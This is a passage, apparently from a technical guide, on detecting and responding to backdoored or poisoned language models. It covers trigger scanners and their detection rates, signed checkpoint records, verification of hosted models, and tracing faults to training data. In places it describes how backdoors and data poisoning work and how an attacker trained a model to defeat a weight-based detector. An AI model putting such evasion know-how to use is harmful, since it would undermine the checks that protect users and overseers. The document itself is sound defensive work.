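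Triggers based on meaning may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This test checked whether the model leaks its poisoned examples, but it did not run the complete Microsoft scanner.

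BAIT, another scanner, looks for the malicious output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer. If the model's continuation is the same whatever the prompt, BAIT flags it as a possible attack. BAIT also assumes a fixed output. On 153 models, it scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that every backdoored model ranks above every clean one and 0.5 is chance.

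Hasan and Hossain (2026) report that result in their review of earlier work in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. They also tested a method that needs only the model's text output. They fed each answer back to the model as its next prompt, so that the conversation drifted towards the text the model was fine-tuned on. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, although a single starting prompt worked only 19% of the time. The planted outputs were obviously malicious, but a tester might not recognise subtly bad advice.

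Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token, and compares this with the change in several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. It worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when the attacker trained the model to avoid this test, the method failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

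| Scanner | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | The model's files | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models |
| BAIT | The probabilities of possible next tokens | Score of 0.98 on 153 models | Included in the score |
| Hasan and Hossain | Text answers, and a way to recognise malicious ones | 5 of 6 | 2 of 25 alarms |
| Khilar | The model's files, its trusted base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models |

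None of these testers knew the trigger. Knowing what kind of behaviour to look for can help, but it doesn't solve the problem. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and assumed that the tester knew which behaviour to look for. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger, because they found other phrases that also made the model misbehave. Trying phrases from a list worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list.

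A scanner's alarm also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of them but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. Some of the others may point to what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut. An attacker can exploit these too, so the firm shouldn't ignore them.

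### Linking the file to the training run

Because scanners miss some backdoors, the firm also needs evidence of where the model came from. Its modelling server can create a signed record each time it saves a checkpoint, containing:

- the step number and the checkpoint's hash;
- a hash of the batch log since the previous checkpoint;
- hashes of the approved data list, software and settings;
- a hash of the previous record.

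The first record also covers the random seeds and starting parameters. Since each record includes the hash of the one before it, nobody can change an old record without breaking every later link. Records for the run's 200 checkpoints would total less than a megabyte.

A record can be false even if its signature is valid. If the cloud provider held the signing key, it could sign a false history. In the running example, the key belongs on the firm's server, and the replay audits test whether the provider's gradients match the batches in the log.

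The file the firm releases won't have the same hash as the last checkpoint, because software normally removes the optimizer's averages, which shrinks the file from about 50 GB to 8 GB, and may then convert the parameters to another format. The firm should repeat the conversion on a separate machine, check that the result is identical, and sign the new file along with a reference to the original checkpoint.

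### Checking a model behind a service

If the firm later pays a provider to run the model for customers, it may no longer be able to read the file in use. It could ask the provider for a hash, but a dishonest provider could send the correct hash while running a different model, for example a smaller one to save money. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) cites a method that made an image classifier 49 times smaller and reduced its accuracy by only 0.33%.

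*VerIDeep* checks the model with inputs whose answers are unusually sensitive to the parameters. Suppose part of a network calculates w × x and replaces negative results with zero. Changing w from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output from 5 to 6 if x is 10, but leaves it at zero if x is −1. The owner uses a trusted copy of the model to find inputs that reveal small changes and together activate as many of the network's units as possible. The owner records the correct answers and later sends the same inputs to the service.

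He and colleagues detected more than 99% of the changes with fewer than ten queries. The inputs look like ordinary ones, so the provider can't easily recognise them and send them to an honest copy. The method can't help a customer who never had a trusted copy. If the trusted copy already has a backdoor, a perfect match only shows that the backdoor is still there.

The experiments predate today's language models, which often generate text by random sampling. To check such a model, the firm would need access to token probabilities and would have to allow for small rounding differences between machines.

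### Comparing models with two rival experts

Suppose two providers each offer a model that predicts how proteins interact. A customer wants to know which model makes smaller errors on average, but can afford few laboratory tests of the predictions. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows how two competing experts can help, provided that at least one is honest.

In the simplest version, the customer picks random proteins and asks both experts for the true answers and the two models' predictions. If the experts agree, the answer must be right, because one of them is honest. If they disagree, the customer checks one disputed answer to find out which expert is lying, then relies on the other for the rest. One laboratory test may therefore be enough, even if the comparison covers 10,000 proteins. With a single expert, the customer would have to keep testing a share of the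 answers itself.

However, a backdoor that affects one input in a billion hardly changes the average error, so comparing the models on random inputs would miss it. Canetti and colleagues also describe a more precise version that concentrates on inputs where the two models disagree. If the models were identical except for a backdoor in one, those inputs would be the triggers. But finding them can, in general, take the experts time that grows exponentially with the size of the input. For now, the method is better suited to settling disputes about accuracy than to proving that a model is safe.

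### Tracing a fault to its source

If a bad answer turns up after training, the firm will want to know which data caused it. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes CalTrain, a system that trains a model on encrypted data from several contributors, with part of the work done inside an enclave. For each training example, CalTrain stores the label, the source, a hash, and a fingerprint, which is the list of numbers that the finished model produces for the example just before its final layer.

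When the model makes a mistake, an investigator calculates the fingerprint of the input that caused it and looks for the most similar training examples with the same label. The investigator then asks the people who contributed those examples for the originals and checks the hashes to make sure nobody has swapped them. Training took 6% to 22% longer, depending on how many layers ran inside the enclave.

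Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model with a backdoor that made it identify anyone as the actor A. J. Buckley. For a picture of the director Ridley Scott with the trigger, the nine closest training examples were all poisoned. For a picture of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, three of the nine were ordinary labelling mistakes and the other six were poisoned. Only about half of the 1,000 pictures listed for Buckley in the original public dataset showed him. The method can therefore find careless contributors as well as hostile ones, but it doesn't show whether a contributor meant to do harm.

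Similar fingerprints don't prove that an example caused the mistake. Newer attribution methods, such as TracIn (2020), try to measure the effect of each example through its gradient:

change in loss on the bad answer ≈ −η × (training gradient · bad answer's gradient)

Here η is the learning rate, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. If η is 0.1 and the gradients are (2, 0) and (1, 1), training on the example reduces the loss on the bad answer by about 0.2, which makes that answer more likely. The investigator repeats the calculation at several checkpoints and adds up the effects.

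Calculating the gradients for all the firm's data at one checkpoint would cost about as much as the original run. Since gradients add up, the firm could instead calculate one total for each partner. The partners supplied a tenth of the data, so this would cost roughly $500 to $1,800 per checkpoint. The result is an approximation, partly because AdamW doesn't apply gradients directly. A more convincing test is to retrain without the suspected partner's data and see whether the fault disappears. If secure aggregation hid a partner's updates, none of this works unless the partner cooperates.

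### The firm's acceptance procedure

The firm should write down its reasons for refusing a model before it sees any results, because it will be tempted to excuse problems once it has paid for the run. It can then make its decision in five steps:

1. Check every record from the starting parameters to the final file. Confirm that the seeds, data, software and settings are the approved ones.
2. Review the replay audits and the logs of who had access to the run. Find out the cause of every mismatch, including those that look like rounding errors.
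3. Run ordinary tests on the final model and several earlier checkpoints, with separate results for each partner's kind of record. A difference of half a point may mean nothing, since Böther and colleagues saw scores vary by up to 0.92 points when only the data order changed. A sudden drop between two checkpoints deserves an investigation.
4. Scan for backdoors with at least two different methods. Also fine-tune a copy of the model to respond to a harmless trigger, and check whether the scanners find it. If they don't, their failure to find anything in the original means little. Microsoft's scanner may have to wait until the firm has trained the model to chat, because it relies on chat markers.
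5. Decide what the model may be used for. A missed backdoor does more damage in an agent that runs commands than in a program that suggests recipes. The firm can approve the second use and refuse the first, or require a person to approve each command.

The table shows how to respond to the most likely problems.

| Finding | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The delivered file doesn't match its signed hash, but a stored copy does | Refuse the file, use the stored copy and find out who changed the other one |
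| A record is missing or has a bad signature | Refuse the model, unless the firm can repeat the training from the last verified checkpoint and get the same result |
| A replayed step differs by more than the limit, and the firm can't explain why | Refuse the model, check more of the earlier steps, and restart on another provider's machines from a checkpoint before the first suspicious one |
| One partner sent a false update in the federated stage | Return to the checkpoint before that partner's first suspicious update and continue without the partner |
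| A source in the main dataset was poisoned | Remove it and retrain from the beginning |
| A scanner reports a possible trigger | Test it on many prompts, and refuse the model if the bad behaviour is repeatable |
| The scans find nothing, but the firm has no training records | Treat the model like a stranger's download and keep it away from sensitive work |

Returning to an earlier checkpoint would rarely help with poisoned data in the main run, because the loader mixes all the sources from the start. Each partner supplies about 5,000 tokens of every million-token batch, so even the first checkpoint would have been trained on every partner's data. If an attacker had planted 250 documents at random places in the run, the first would appear, on average, at around step 400 of 100,000.

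The firm could instead try to remove the backdoor with more training, but in experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean training switched a backdoor off without removing it. A new run is cheap enough that the firm should retrain whenever it has good evidence of a backdoor. A company whose run cost millions would have more reason to try a repair, but it would have to accept the risk that the backdoor was still there.
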